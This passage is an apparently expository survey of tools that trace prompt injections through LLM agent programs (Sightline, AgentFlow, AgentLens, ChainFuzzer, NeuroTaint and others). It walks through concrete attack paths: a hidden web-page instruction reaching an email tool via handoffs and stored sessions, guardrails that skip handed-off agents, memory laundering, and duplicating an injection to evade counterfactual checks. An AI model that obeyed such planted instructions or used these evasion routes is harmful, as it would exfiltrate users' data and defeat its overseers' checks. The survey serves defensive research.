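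Sightline uses the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. It runs the recorded prompt and output through a model once and measures how strongly the output positions attend to each placeholder. Because a model can attend to text without using it, a classifier trained on labelled calls then predicts which placeholders the model used to produce the output. If the model is closed, Sightline can measure attention in an open model instead.

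The researchers also prove that weak attention does not make a placeholder safe. In their example, a placeholder receives about two billionths of the attention with its recorded value, but with another value it receives nearly all the attention and reverses the output. They compare this to a program branch that did not run, whose code had no effect this time but could have one on different input. The example is artificial, and it shows that this can happen in a model but not how often it does.

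They also had other models propose new values for 100 placeholders and ran the prompts again. Whether the placeholder reached the output stayed the same in 96–98% of pairs. This suggests that the results hold for ordinary values, which the models were required to propose, but hostile values were not tested. The figure also combines used and ignored placeholders. If about 13 of the 100 were ignored, which is the usual share, the two to four pairs that changed could be a large fraction of that group.

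Sightline's error guarantee has a similar limit. Its threshold can be set to miss about 1% of true flows on average while removing 44–66% of the false ones, if new calls resemble the labelled calls used to set the threshold. An attacker who chooses a value to evade the analysis has no reason to meet that condition.

Štorek and colleagues face the same difficulty with GIF, which measures how much the model's output shifts when a piece of the prompt changes slightly. They have a computer-checked proof that GIF does not underestimate this influence for very small changes. But they say they do not study how the model behaves under arbitrary changes to the prompt, and replacing a shop name with an instruction is a large change.

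Both methods are more useful once the hostile text is present. Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks against agents that use tools. Sightline removed half of the labels from inputs that had not influenced a tool call and kept almost all the labels that linked an attack to its source. Combined with a rule that blocks sensitive calls carrying an untrusted label, it stopped all 34 attack calls. The test was small but relevant, because Sightline examined the attacker's actual text rather than predicting its effect from an ordinary value.

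A static analyser that scans a program before anyone attacks it cannot do the same. One could test PRISM's assumption by replacing each value labelled "Ignored" with an instruction and running the call again, but neither paper includes that experiment. Until someone does it, the "Ignored" label is a reasonable basis for ranking reports, but not for discarding a report when an outsider controls the value.

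If the shop name never helps the model write a query, the developer can delete `seller` from the template so that its value can't affect the output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the paper that introduced the Fides defence, describes a run-time version of this idea by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the messages that influenced a response and then generates the response again from those messages alone.

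## How does an injected instruction spread through an agent program?

PRISM and Sightline analyse one model call at a time. An agent program makes many calls, and text that gets through one can move to another agent with different tools, or stay in a stored conversation until someone starts a new run. The developer's code may contain no function call or assignment for these steps, because the agent framework carries them out.

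Wang and colleagues built AgentFlow, a static analyser for Python agent programs, to recover the missing steps. They argue that earlier work on prompt-to-tool injection, including LLMSmith, AgentFuzz, TaintP2X and the research on prompt-to-SQL attacks, tracked dependencies in code and did not model those that a framework creates. Four of these matter most for injection:

- a tool list, which lets an agent call every tool on it;
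- a handoff, which lets one agent transfer the task to another;
- a shared session, which stores a conversation that several agents can read;
- an approval policy, which makes the program wait for a decision before it runs a tool.

### A program with two agents

Wang and colleagues use a small program in the style of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a framework for building agents, as their example. Shortened to seven lines, it looks like this:

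```
1  memory = SQLiteSession("ResearchMem", "mem.db")
2  @function_tool
3  def web_search(query): ...
4  send_email = HostedMCPTool(require_approval="always")
5  ops = Agent("OpsAgent", tools=[send_email])
6  research = Agent("ResearchAgent", tools=[web_search], handoffs=[ops])
7  Runner.run(research, request, session=memory)
```

The user asks ResearchAgent to look up recent news and notify a colleague. Only ResearchAgent can search the web, and only OpsAgent can send email. The search tool, `web_search`, is an ordinary function that the program registers as a tool. The email tool, `send_email`, runs on an outside MCP server, so the program does not contain its code. A reviewer who checked each agent separately might approve both, but together they let text from any web page reach a tool that sends data out of the company.

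An ordinary call graph contains none of the links that make this possible:

| What the agents can do | Where the program declares it | What the call graph contains |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchAgent calls `web_search` | Tool list, line 6 | The function, with no caller |
| ResearchAgent transfers the task to OpsAgent | Handoff list, line 6 | Two calls that create agents, and none between the agents |
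| One agent reads what another stored | Session argument, line 7 | A call that creates the session, but no read or write |
| OpsAgent calls `send_email` after approval | Lines 4 and 5 | A call that creates the tool, whose code is on another server |

An analyser could also read the framework's own source code, but this would probably replace missed links with false ones. If the framework uses one general routine to run whichever tool the model names, a simple call graph will connect every agent to every tool.

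### The agent dependency graph

AgentFlow represents a program as an agent dependency graph, or ADG, with six types of node:

| Node type | Examples in the two-agent program |
|---|---|
| Agent | ResearchAgent and OpsAgent |
| Prompt | The instructions that the developer gives each agent |
| Model | GPT-4o, which both agents use |
| Capability | `web_search` and `send_email` |
| Memory state | The session, ResearchMem |
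| Control policy | The approval requirement on `send_email` |

Three sets of edges link these nodes. Component edges are undirected and record how the developer assembled the program. For example, one joins OpsAgent to `send_email`, and another joins the approval policy to the tool it governs.

Control-flow edges show where execution may go next. AgentFlow derives them from a set of transitions:

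T ⊆ A × (G ∪ {⊥}) × (A ∪ C)

A stands for the agents, G for the control policies and C for the capabilities. Each transition starts at an agent and ends at another agent or a capability. Its middle entry is the policy that execution must pass, or ⊥ if there is none. The handoff in the example is (ResearchAgent, ⊥, OpsAgent), and the email call is (OpsAgent, approval, `send_email`).

Data-flow edges show where information may go. They run from a prompt to an agent, from an agent to a tool as arguments, from a tool to an agent as a result, from one agent to another as a message, and between an agent and a memory in either direction.

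AgentFlow over-approximates, so an edge means only that the program permits the step.

It builds the graph in three stages:

1. It recognises framework constructs in the source code and traces each name back to its definition. It finds, for instance, that `send_email` in OpsAgent's tool list refers to the hosted tool in line 4. It then records simple facts, such as "OpsAgent may call `send_email`".
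2. It uses these facts to connect each agent to its own prompt, model, tools and memory. If a policy covers a tool call, the control-flow path goes through the policy node.
3. It adds the links between agents. A handoff becomes a control-flow edge, and a message becomes a data-flow edge. If one agent writes to a session and another reads from it, data can flow from the first agent through the session to the second.

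The first stage needs rules for each framework, because developers declare the same thing differently in different frameworks. A single LangGraph command can update shared data and name the next step, so AgentFlow extracts both a data-flow fact and a control-flow fact from it. The current rules cover 143 constructs in five frameworks. The later stages and the queries use only the common facts.

Wang and colleagues tested the construction by running AgentFlow and two existing tools, Agentic Radar and Agent-Wiz, on 60 programs. AgentFlow analysed 59 of them and recovered 1,222 data-flow edges. The other two tools recovered none, and Agentic Radar failed on 29 programs.

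These figures show that AgentFlow records a type of link that the other tools leave out, but they don't measure how many of its links are correct. Two of the researchers checked the graphs against the source code, but the paper gives no error rate for the links. The counts also depend on the counting method, since AgentFlow reported 599 prompts in this sample but only 434 in a larger one that included the same 60 programs.

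### From a web page to an email

Suppose an attacker has published a web page with a hidden instruction to email the user's conversation to an outside address. The instruction can travel through the two-agent program as follows:

1. ResearchAgent calls `web_search`, and the page comes back as the tool's result. In the graph, this is a data-flow edge from `web_search` to ResearchAgent.
2. ResearchAgent hands the task to OpsAgent. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the model sees a handoff as one more tool, with a name such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. The page can therefore influence whether the handoff happens, although here the user's request calls for one anyway.
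3. OpsAgent takes over and by default sees the entire previous conversation, including the page.
4. OpsAgent chooses a recipient and a text for the email, and these become the arguments of `send_email`.

The developer can set a filter on the handoff, and OpenAI supplies a ready-made one that removes tool calls from the history. This filter would help if the instruction appeared only in the search result, but if ResearchAgent had already repeated the instruction in its own message, that message would presumably remain. The ADG definition places policies only on control flow, so an ADG cannot record that a filter removed text from a data flow.

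The session provides a slower route. OpenAI's *Sessions* explains that the framework adds the stored history to the input before each run and stores all new items, including tool calls, afterwards. In the run above, the session makes little difference because OpsAgent already receives the page through the handoff. But if someone starts OpsAgent the next day with the same session and asks it to send a routine reminder, the page is in the history from the start, even though nobody has searched the web that day. A filter on the handoff may not help, because the second run has no handoff.

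The approval policy is the only check between OpsAgent and the email. With `require_approval` set to "always", the program pauses before the tool runs. However, OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a callback, a function that developers can supply to approve or reject approval requests automatically. A policy node in the graph therefore does not guarantee that a person will read the email.

Whether a check catches an injected instruction also depends on where the check is placed. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an approval pause still works after a handoff, but an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain. An input guardrail on OpsAgent would check yesterday's page if someone started OpsAgent directly, because the framework adds the history to its input, but it would not run after a handoff from ResearchAgent. An input guardrail on ResearchAgent would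 run before the search added the page to the conversation. An analyser that marked OpsAgent as guarded would therefore be wrong about the route through the handoff. OpenAI recommends placing validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

### The prompt-to-tool query

Once AgentFlow has the graph, it searches for risks with a query. In slightly simplified notation, the query is:

R₁ = {(p, a) : p is a prompt source, and data-flow edges lead from p to agent a}

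R₂ = {(a, c) : c is a sensitive tool, and control-flow edges lead from agent a to c}

Findings = {(p, a, c) : (p, a) ∈ R₁, (a, c) ∈ R₂, and a has a direct argument edge to c}

If both agents' instructions count as prompt sources, the two-agent program has two findings, both involving OpsAgent and `send_email`. One starts from OpsAgent's own instructions, and the other from ResearchAgent's instructions, which can influence OpsAgent through the handoff.

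The hostile web page appears in neither finding because the query uses prompt nodes as sources, and the page enters the graph as a tool result. The query therefore flags the right tool but does not show that text from an outsider can reach it. It would produce the finding that starts from OpsAgent's instructions even if ResearchAgent did not exist and OpsAgent never read anything from outside the company. A query that also accepted tools such as `web_search` as sources would find the actual attack path, and the graph already contains the edges this requires.

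Wang and colleagues do not specify which prompts they count as sources. Nearly every agent has instructions, so if all instructions counted, the query would report almost every agent that can pass arguments to a sensitive tool. But the researchers sampled 100 agents that had privileged tools and no report, so the implementation must count only some prompts as sources or miss some edges.

Requiring a direct argument edge prevents the query from reporting ResearchAgent, which cannot write an email even though control-flow edges lead from it through OpsAgent to `send_email`. However, the requirement would also make the query miss a tool that takes no arguments, such as one that refunds the customer on screen, unless AgentFlow recorded an argument edge anyway.

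Finally, the query doesn't exclude guarded paths. It counts a path through the approval policy as a path to the tool, so the email call appears in the results even when approval is set to "always". This is cautious, since an automatic callback may grant the approval, but developers would probably want to see unguarded calls first. The transitions already mark unguarded calls with ⊥ in the middle, so a stricter query could report only those.

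Like the simplest treatment of a model call, the query also assumes that whatever enters an agent can come out again.

### What AgentFlow found in 5,399 programs

Wang and colleagues collected Python repositories from GitHub that import one of the five frameworks. They removed forks, archived projects and those with no construct AgentFlow recognises, which left 5,399 programs. The median analysis took 14 seconds.

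AgentFlow reported 4,357 findings in 238 programs (4.4%), an average of about 18 per affected program. The query appears to count each combination of prompt, agent and tool separately, which would let a few agents and tools produce many findings, so the number of affected programs is the better measure of how widespread the problem is.

The rate varied widely between frameworks:

| Framework | Programs | Programs with a reported risk | Rate | Data-flow constructs that AgentFlow models |
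|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex | 146 | 27 | 18.5% | 7 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 442 | 63 | 14.3% | 12 |
| Semantic Kernel | 41 | 5 | 12.2% | 6 |
| LangChain and LangGraph | 3,823 | 133 | 3.5% | 3 |
| CrewAI | 947 | 10 | 1.1% | 4 |

Some of the difference in rates between frameworks may come from what AgentFlow can recognise, so the rates don't show that CrewAI programs are safer than LlamaIndex programs. AgentFlow models six or more data-flow constructs in each of the three frameworks with high rates, but only three or four in each of the two with low rates. Five frameworks are too few to establish a pattern, and some may have fewer constructs to model. LangChain and LangGraph make up 71% of the programs, so any constructs AgentFlow misses in them would also lower the overall rate.

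The most common danger AgentFlow found was sending data out, in 129 programs, followed by file access in 74, database queries in 42, and command or code execution in 41. Some programs belong to more than one group. In TaintP2X's results, most paths led to code or command execution. The difference may be partly because AgentFlow classifies whole tools, such as one that sends email, while TaintP2X looks for dangerous functions in the code.

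Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 AgentFlow reports against the source code and found a precision of 73%. Given the sample size, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 81%. The paper doesn't describe any attacks on the running programs or confirmations from developers.

Of the 27 errors, 25 had a valid path through the graph, but the researchers considered the tool at the end harmless:

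- 13 tools read local files but could not write or delete them;
- seven ran database queries that only read data;
- five were calculators that could not run general code.

The paper does not explain the other two. If AgentFlow could recognise all 25 cases, 73 of the remaining 75 reports (97%) would be correct.

But some of these errors may be real flaws. The file group includes tools that allow path traversal (reading files outside the intended directory). Devika has CVE numbers for flaws that let an attacker read local files, and the prompt-to-SQL attacks included reading other people's records. If all 20 cases of reading files or data were harmful, the precision would be 93% instead of 73%. The correct figure depends on what each tool can read and whether an attacker can get the result.

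None of the 25 explained errors involves a guard, even though the query includes guarded paths. Either almost none of the 100 reports had an effective guard, or the reviewers counted guarded paths as vulnerabilities. If they did count them, the 73% would be harder to compare with results from tools that account for guards.

The researchers also examined 100 agents that had privileged tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. The main causes were custom wrappers around commands or groups of tools, tools that the program attaches at runtime, custom agent coordination, and some LangGraph-specific bindings. The paper does not give the total number of unreported agents with privileged tools, so recall cannot be calculated. About 90 would contain a missed risk if there were 1,000 such agents, or about 900 if there were 10,000.

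### Did earlier tools miss these paths?

The claim that earlier work overlooked framework dependencies is only partly right about the link between an agent and its tools. LLMSmith could already follow some implicit calls, and Agent Audit, by Zhang and colleagues, covers much of that link with a shortcut that treats the parameters of registered tools as untrusted.

The shortcut does not work for the rest of the example. Agent Audit follows data only within one function, so it cannot trace the page through the handoff or the session. It also cannot mark the parameters of `send_email`, because the program contains no function for that tool. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrate a scan of a CrewAI project that looks for missing authentication between agents, but this check does not trace text between them. AgentFlow does add something new for handoffs and shared sessions.

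The paper does not report how many findings involve a handoff or a shared session, so it is less clear how much this addition matters in practice. In a sample of 98 programs, AgentFlow found 403 links between an agent and a tool, 50 between two agents, and 36 between an agent and a memory. If the findings have a similar mix, most may involve only one agent and its own tools, a case that a shortcut can often handle.

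Wang and colleagues planned to run the other available tools on all 5,399 programs, but the results for prompt-to-tool risks cover only AgentFlow. They don't show how many of the 238 programs TaintP2X or Agent Audit would also have flagged.

AgentFlow's graph does not cover the code inside a tool. It can show that an agent may call a calculator, but not whether the calculator accepts only arithmetic or runs any Python it receives. Agent Audit can find a call to `eval` inside the calculator, but it cannot determine whether an outsider's text reaches the agent.

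The graph can show which agents call a tool and what outside text those agents may have read, and code analysis can then show whether the tool does anything dangerous with its arguments. Wang and colleagues recommend combining the two analyses. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* also describes the structure that AgentFlow recovers as useful, but recommends adding evidence about sources, trust boundaries and guards.

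### AgentLens: from a path to a test

Wang and colleagues also suggest using the graph to select paths to test on a running agent. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with its own graph. As in the ADG, the nodes include model interfaces, tools and memory, and the edges represent calls, data flow and control flow.

AgentLens then labels components in the graph with possible weaknesses, which it takes from public vulnerability reports and from a scan of the code by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It also adds the agent's guardrails to the graph, including what each one checks and which rule it applies. The result is an "audit knowledge graph".

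To find possible attacks, AgentLens traces paths from places where outside text can enter to critical operations, such as a shell command or a file write. It removes duplicates and gives each remaining path a priority:

priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length

Each value is relative to the highest among the paths. Paths with more severe weaknesses rank higher, and longer paths rank lower because more steps can fail. The ranking matters only when time is short, and the team tested every path in the main experiments.

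For each path, a language model writes a test that accounts for the recorded guardrails. It also writes a task of up to five turns, because some tools run only after the agent has done earlier work. AgentLens gives this task to the agent and checks the outcome against conditions the team set in advance. Security experts then review the findings.

AgentLens was tested on five popular coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. It marked 535 components as possibly weak, but only 70 paths remained after filtering. Of these, 44 led to vulnerabilities that were confirmed by running the agent, and 12 have received CVE numbers. An audit took about 40 minutes per agent. The paths matter because an agent can have many marked components but few paths. Goose, for example, had 303 marked components, more than the other four agents combined, but only 12 paths.

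An injected instruction can also cross from one model to another in Aider. In its "architect" mode, one model plans a change and a second model edits the files. Lv and colleagues found that a setting turns off the check made on the plan before the second model acts on it. In CVE-2026-10175, which covers this handoff, the hostile text comes from a project's README file.

Aider makes the handoff with an ordinary function call, which a conventional call graph could include. AgentFlow instead relies on recognisable framework constructs, and Wang and colleagues exclude finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw from their study. The two systems therefore cover largely different software.

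On Aider, AgentLens found eight vulnerabilities, compared with three for Agent Audit and none for AgentFuzz. AgentFuzz identified 171 call chains in Aider, but none of the 30 prompts it generated reached a sink. On Langflow, a tool for building agents, AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities, AgentFuzz three and Agent Audit none. AgentLens found fewer vulnerabilities on Aider when any one of the graph, the weakness marks, the guardrail information or the multi-turn tasks was removed. In five repeated runs with the same graph, it found seven or eight.

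In a separate test on 20 known OpenClaw vulnerabilities, AgentLens found 15 and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model it used, may have been trained on public reports of these vulnerabilities. But without AgentLens, the same model found none in one run and two in each of two other runs, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain the result. For the five coding agents, the number of vulnerabilities AgentLens missed is unknown.

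The 12 CVEs help fill a gap in the earlier record, where the attacker was almost always the user. In at least four of them, the hostile text comes from a README file, comments in a repository or the response of an outside tool server. Not all 12 are prompt-to-tool injections. One concerns a login code that Roo-Code sends without encryption, and exploiting it requires no injected text.

A confirmed vulnerability can also depend on help from the user. In CVE-2026-10177, Aider sends a request to a cloud provider's metadata address, an internal address that can give out credentials. In the test, AgentLens placed the address in a README file, but it also wrote the user message asking Aider to fetch it. Aider also asks the user to confirm before it fetches a page. The test shows that Aider does not check where the address leads, but not that a hostile README could trigger the request if the user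 had asked for something else.

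## How can an injection be followed across tool calls, memory and the model's choices?

AgentFlow's graph shows which steps a program permits, but not which ones an agent takes in a given run. ChainFuzzer makes an agent carry out a chosen sequence of tool calls and checks whether hostile data reaches the last one. NeuroTaint analyzes the log of a finished run, and also looks for outside text that changed the agent's choice of tool without appearing in the call.

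### Chains of tools

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they execute a stranger's code. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) use this example in *ChainFuzzer* to explain what they call a multi-tool vulnerability.

ChainFuzzer works backwards from the dangerous tools:

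1. It reads each tool's code and looks for sinks such as shell commands, database queries and web requests. It keeps a tool only if the tool's input can influence the arguments of a sink.
2. It looks for other tools that could supply this input. In a direct dependency, one tool returns a value, such as a web address, that fits another tool's parameter. In a stored dependency, one tool writes to a file or database, and another later reads or runs what is there.
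3. It links the tools into chains, and a language model discards chains that no realistic task would need.

In the patch example, the search and the download have a direct dependency, while saving the file and running it have a stored dependency. Wu and colleagues checked 200 chains by hand and found every link correct in 183 of them (91.5%). They did not measure how many real chains their method missed.

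ChainFuzzer must then get the agent to follow the chain. It has a language model write a step-by-step request, runs the agent and compares the recorded calls with the intended ones. If they differ, the model looks for the cause, such as the agent not creating a file that a later step needs, or passing a file's contents where the tool expected its path. ChainFuzzer then edits the part of the prompt that failed and tries again. It accepts a prompt once the agent has completed the chain five times in a row. On the 200 sampled chains, the agent completed the chain in 27% of runs with the first draft and 95% with the repaired prompt. AgentFuzz, by Liu and colleagues, also revises prompts in response to feedback, but aims to reach a sink rather than follow a set sequence of tools.

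Finally, ChainFuzzer puts hostile test data into the user's message or into outside content that a tool reads, and monitors the sink. If the model refuses the data, ChainFuzzer tries it in other forms.

ChainFuzzer was tested on 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools, with GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. It extracted 2,388 chains, wrote stable prompts for 2,213 of them, and reported 365 vulnerabilities in 19 agents, 302 of which needed more than one tool. The hostile data came from the user in 225 cases and from outside content in 140. Forged web requests were the only type of vulnerability where it came more often from outside content (53 of 97), probably because agents often take web addresses from pages they have retrieved.

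Fixing the 365 vulnerabilities would probably take fewer than 365 separate repairs. ChainFuzzer identified only 199 tools with a reachable sink, so even if all of them were vulnerable, they would average nearly two vulnerabilities each. Several chains probably end at the same tool, where one repair could block them all.

The 140 cases with outside content are valuable because the earlier record contains so few. But ChainFuzzer also generated the user's request in these tests, and that request led the agent through the chain. The results therefore show that a hostile page can do harm once a user has asked for those steps, but they don't show that the page could start those steps itself. The danger is realistic when a user asks the agent to find and apply a patch, but less so when the chain is one that users would rarely request.

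The agents averaged about 50 tools each. *ToFu* (2026) describes a later fuzzer that tests tools individually, and says that finding useful sequences across large collections of tools is still an open problem.

ChainFuzzer also confirms a flaw only when the test data influences the sink's arguments. It would miss a hostile ticket that leads the ticket assistant to choose the refund tool if nothing from the ticket appears in the call.

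### Three kinds of flow

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, introduced NeuroTaint to cover such cases. It reads a log of the agent's tool calls, their arguments and results, and the model's intermediate reasoning. A policy file lists which tools are sources, such as web search, and which are sinks, such as sending email. For each sink call, NeuroTaint looks for an earlier source that influenced it through one of three flows:

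- **Explicit content propagation:** some of the source's text, or its meaning, appears in the sink's arguments.
- **Implicit control influence:** the source changes whether the agent calls a sink, or which one it calls, but the source's content does not appear in the arguments.
- **Asynchronous provenance reuse:** the source and the sink are in different sessions, or the content passes through stored memory on the way.

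Memory reuse can overlap with either of the other flows, because a stored note may supply the text of an email or influence the decision to send one.

In the team's example of explicit propagation, a research agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to rewrite a patient note in polished language and include it in its memo. The memo then describes the patient's cancer and treatment in new words. A search for sentences copied from the note would find nothing, although the meaning is the same.

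The example of implicit influence uses an agent that normally passes search results to a code tool. A poisoned search result contains a false compliance rule requiring all results to go first to an outside address. The agent calls a web-request tool instead of the code tool and sends the data there. This case doesn't quite fit the definition, because the address in the call also appears in the poisoned result. The refund example fits better, since that call may need no arguments.

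In the memory example, an agent stores a document containing a confidential revenue forecast. Three days later, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the stored text and includes the forecast. The second session's log shows only the retrieval and the report, not the original document. The stored text contains no instruction, so this is an information flow but not a prompt injection. NeuroTaint reports where the content went, and a person decides whether that was harmful.

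### The provenance graph

NeuroTaint arranges the log as a provenance graph whose nodes are tool calls. Each edge has a confidence score and a label that identifies the original source.

When the agent writes text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the text's labels with it. It also saves the whole graph at the end of the session and reloads it at the start of the next. If the agent later retrieves the text, NeuroTaint restores its labels. In the forecast example, this reconnects the report to the document from the first session. NeuroTaint waits for a sink call before deciding whether to raise an alert, because the agent may never use the retrieved text for anything sensitive. It then compares the call's arguments with every source that the graph connects to the call.

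It makes up to four comparisons, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Marker:** NeuroTaint adds a random string to the source's result and looks for that string in the arguments.
2. **Wording:** it measures the longest sequence that the source and the argument share, as a fraction of the shorter text. A score of 0.15 counts as a match.
3. **Meaning:** it converts both texts into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the vectors align. The usual threshold is 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
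4. **Sections:** it splits a long source into chunks and compares each one separately, because a single hostile paragraph has little effect on the vector for a whole page.

The marker works only if NeuroTaint can alter tool results while the agent is running, so it cannot be used on logs from past runs. The wording threshold is also low. If the lengths are in words, a 20-word argument needs to share only three words with the source, in the same order, which ordinary English texts often do by chance.

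### When memory rewrites the evidence

Many agents store a summary instead of the original text, which makes the source harder to trace. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the part of an injection that triggers an action can survive in the summary while the malicious wording and the record of its source disappear.

In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) consider an attacker who plants only parts of an instruction in outside sources. The agent combines the parts in a summary, which it stores as its own work. A digital signature would not expose the attack, because the agent did write the summary.

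MemLineage therefore records which older entries influenced each new one and gives each link a weight. If an unbroken chain of strong links leads back to an outside source, it treats the new entry as untrusted. The hard part is choosing how strong a link must be. In one test, Ouyang and Hou simulated links that become weaker with each rewriting:

w = 0.9 × 0.7^(K − 1)

Here w is the weight of the link at step K. The first link has a weight of 0.9, the fourth about 0.31 and the fifth about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, MemLineage would trace the source through four rewrites and lose it at the fifth. A lower threshold would keep the connection but probably also mark more harmless memories as untrusted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this kind of tracing, calls the provenance of agent memory underdeveloped.

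### Would the agent have made the call anyway?

If none of the four comparisons finds a match but the graph still connects a source to the sink call, NeuroTaint applies a counterfactual test. It considers a version of the run in which neutral text, such as a message that the search found nothing relevant, replaces the source's result. The team defines the source as having influenced the call if, in that version, the call would be missing or have different arguments.

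For example, an email posing as a policy update tells an agent to forward mail to a new address. The agent later forwards an ordinary customer message, whose text has nothing in common with the email. Without the email, the agent would have had no reason to forward the message.

NeuroTaint does not carry out the second run. Instead, in the prompt that Cai and colleagues print, it gives a language model both contexts and asks whether the agent would still make the call. This uses only 457 tokens per question on average and has no side effects, but the result is only a prediction, with a confidence score that the model assigns to its own answer.

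The test also removes one source at a time. If a call depends on two sources together, removing either one stops it, and NeuroTaint reports both. But if either source would be enough alone, the call still happens after each removal, and the test reports neither. An attacker could exploit this by planting the same instruction on two pages. *CausalArmor* measures influence by leaving out one piece of text at a time, so it may have the same weakness. A simple precaution would be to remove all the untrusted sources together first.

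Even a correct result shows only that some data influenced the agent's action, which doesn't prove an attack. If a user asks an agent to email a summary of a web page, the email should depend on the page.

### NeuroTaint against Fides

Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with Fides, a defence that attaches trust labels to data and applies a policy to those labels. They built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios, 20 in each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, the source is meant to reach or influence the sink. They also used two existing benchmarks of unsafe agent behaviour, InjecAgent and ToolEmu.

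| Benchmark | What a detector should flag | NeuroTaint F1 | Fides F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaintBench | Influence from source to sink | 0.928 | 0.522 |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | Unsafe actions | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | Unsafe actions | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| ToolEmu, 79 selected cases | Unsafe actions | 0.760 | 0.760 |

On TaintBench, NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, while Fides found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms. The difference was largest for flows across sessions or agents, where NeuroTaint found 28 of 30 and Fides found five. Of the 40 flows involving implicit influence, NeuroTaint found 37 and Fides found 17. In seven of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, the agent had rewritten the text several times.

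The two tools perform almost equally well on the older benchmarks. On ToolEmu, both found 97.4% of the unsafe cases with a precision of 62.3%. The evidence that NeuroTaint is better therefore comes almost entirely from TaintBench.

### How much does the TaintBench result show?

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench around the same three flows that their tool, NeuroTaint, is designed to find. They fixed the labels before comparing the tools, and two of them reviewed every scenario template. This kept the results from affecting the labels, but the choice of scenarios could still favour NeuroTaint.

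The task also suits Fides poorly, because Fides was designed to enforce a policy, not to detect whether rewritten content survived. In the comparison, it treats a path from source to sink as strong evidence of a flow, so it flagged 94 of 140 control scenarios in which the path existed but the content did not travel along it. TaintBench counts these flags as errors, but the same caution may be reasonable in a defence. Ouyang and Hou also note that Fides does not carry its labels through when a model writes a new memory, which is consistent with its poor result across sessions.

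Some of the gap may come from how the team set up Fides. It raised no alerts on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Without those four frameworks, the F1 scores would be about 0.93 for NeuroTaint and 0.58 for Fides. A detector that flagged every scenario would get an F1 of 0.667. NeuroTaint clearly does better than that, but Fides is a weak baseline because its score of 0.522 is lower.

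The NeuroTaint team used a much stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for what they call "safe-control policies", but did not explain which scenarios this covers. If it covers the control scenarios, NeuroTaint was harder to trigger in the cases where it should not have raised an alert.

NeuroTaint raised only one false alarm on the 140 controls, but it wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output only shared a topic with the source. A research agent that reads about a subject and then writes about it will routinely produce this kind of overlap. If half of TaintBench's 200 negative scenarios were like this, NeuroTaint's precision would fall from 92% to about 65%.

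A second model can remove many false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged, it rejected all 16 false alarms and wrongly rejected only eight of the 187 real flows. The reviewer had instructions to treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive data, so it may do worse on ordinary logs.

The labels also describe what each scenario was meant to do, not what happened in a particular run. Most of the tests used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent, NeuroTaint's recall dropped from 93.5% to 54.7%. The team suggests that stronger models may stop an attack before it reaches the sink. If so, many of the "missed" flows never occurred, and the lower recall is a poor measure of how well NeuroTaint analyzes a log.

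### What can a replay show if the model's answer varies?

One could replace NeuroTaint's prediction with a real test by running the agent again without the suspect source. But a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single replay can mislead.

Suppose the ticket assistant issues a refund in 90% of runs with a hostile ticket and in 20% with a neutral one. A single replay with the neutral ticket would still produce a refund one time in five, which would wrongly suggest that the hostile ticket didn't cause the original refund. Conversely, if an agent sends an email in 70% of runs whether or not it has read a certain page, a single replay without the page will produce no email 30% of the time, and the page will wrongly seem to have caused the original email.

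Repeated runs make it possible to estimate the effect of the source:

effect = P(call with the source) − P(call without the source)

For the hostile ticket, this is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. With 20 runs of each version, the margin of error would be about 0.22 either way, which is small enough to show a strong influence. For the harmless page, the margin would be about 0.28, so 20 runs could not rule out a moderate effect.

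More runs narrow the margin of error, but they can't show what would have happened in the logged run. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that a counterfactual about such a model describes what it might have produced, and that the logged answer doesn't change those probabilities. On this view, we can say at most that a neutral ticket would have had an 80% chance of preventing a logged refund. A rival method is designed to keep the alternative answer close to the original, but it requires control over the model's random choices, which the most popular commercial models don't offer.

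*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool for finding the step that caused a failure. The tool reruns the agent many times from a chosen step and reports the range of outcomes with confidence intervals. Hosted models still vary between runs when the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero.

Rerunning from an early step also changes every later choice, so an irrelevant step can appear to matter. Shah's tool therefore picks the last step at which a new decision still makes a clear difference. It can also divide responsibility between steps by testing them in different combinations. In a simulated failure that required two wrong steps, it assigned them nearly equal shares of 0.44 and 0.45. The published checks use only small artificial examples with known answers.

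A replay must also restore the agent's surroundings, including its files, stored memory and anything random in its tools. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with a fixed program in place of the language model and tools that sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored copies of them. The restored runs always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When they restored that too, all 24 matched the original run.

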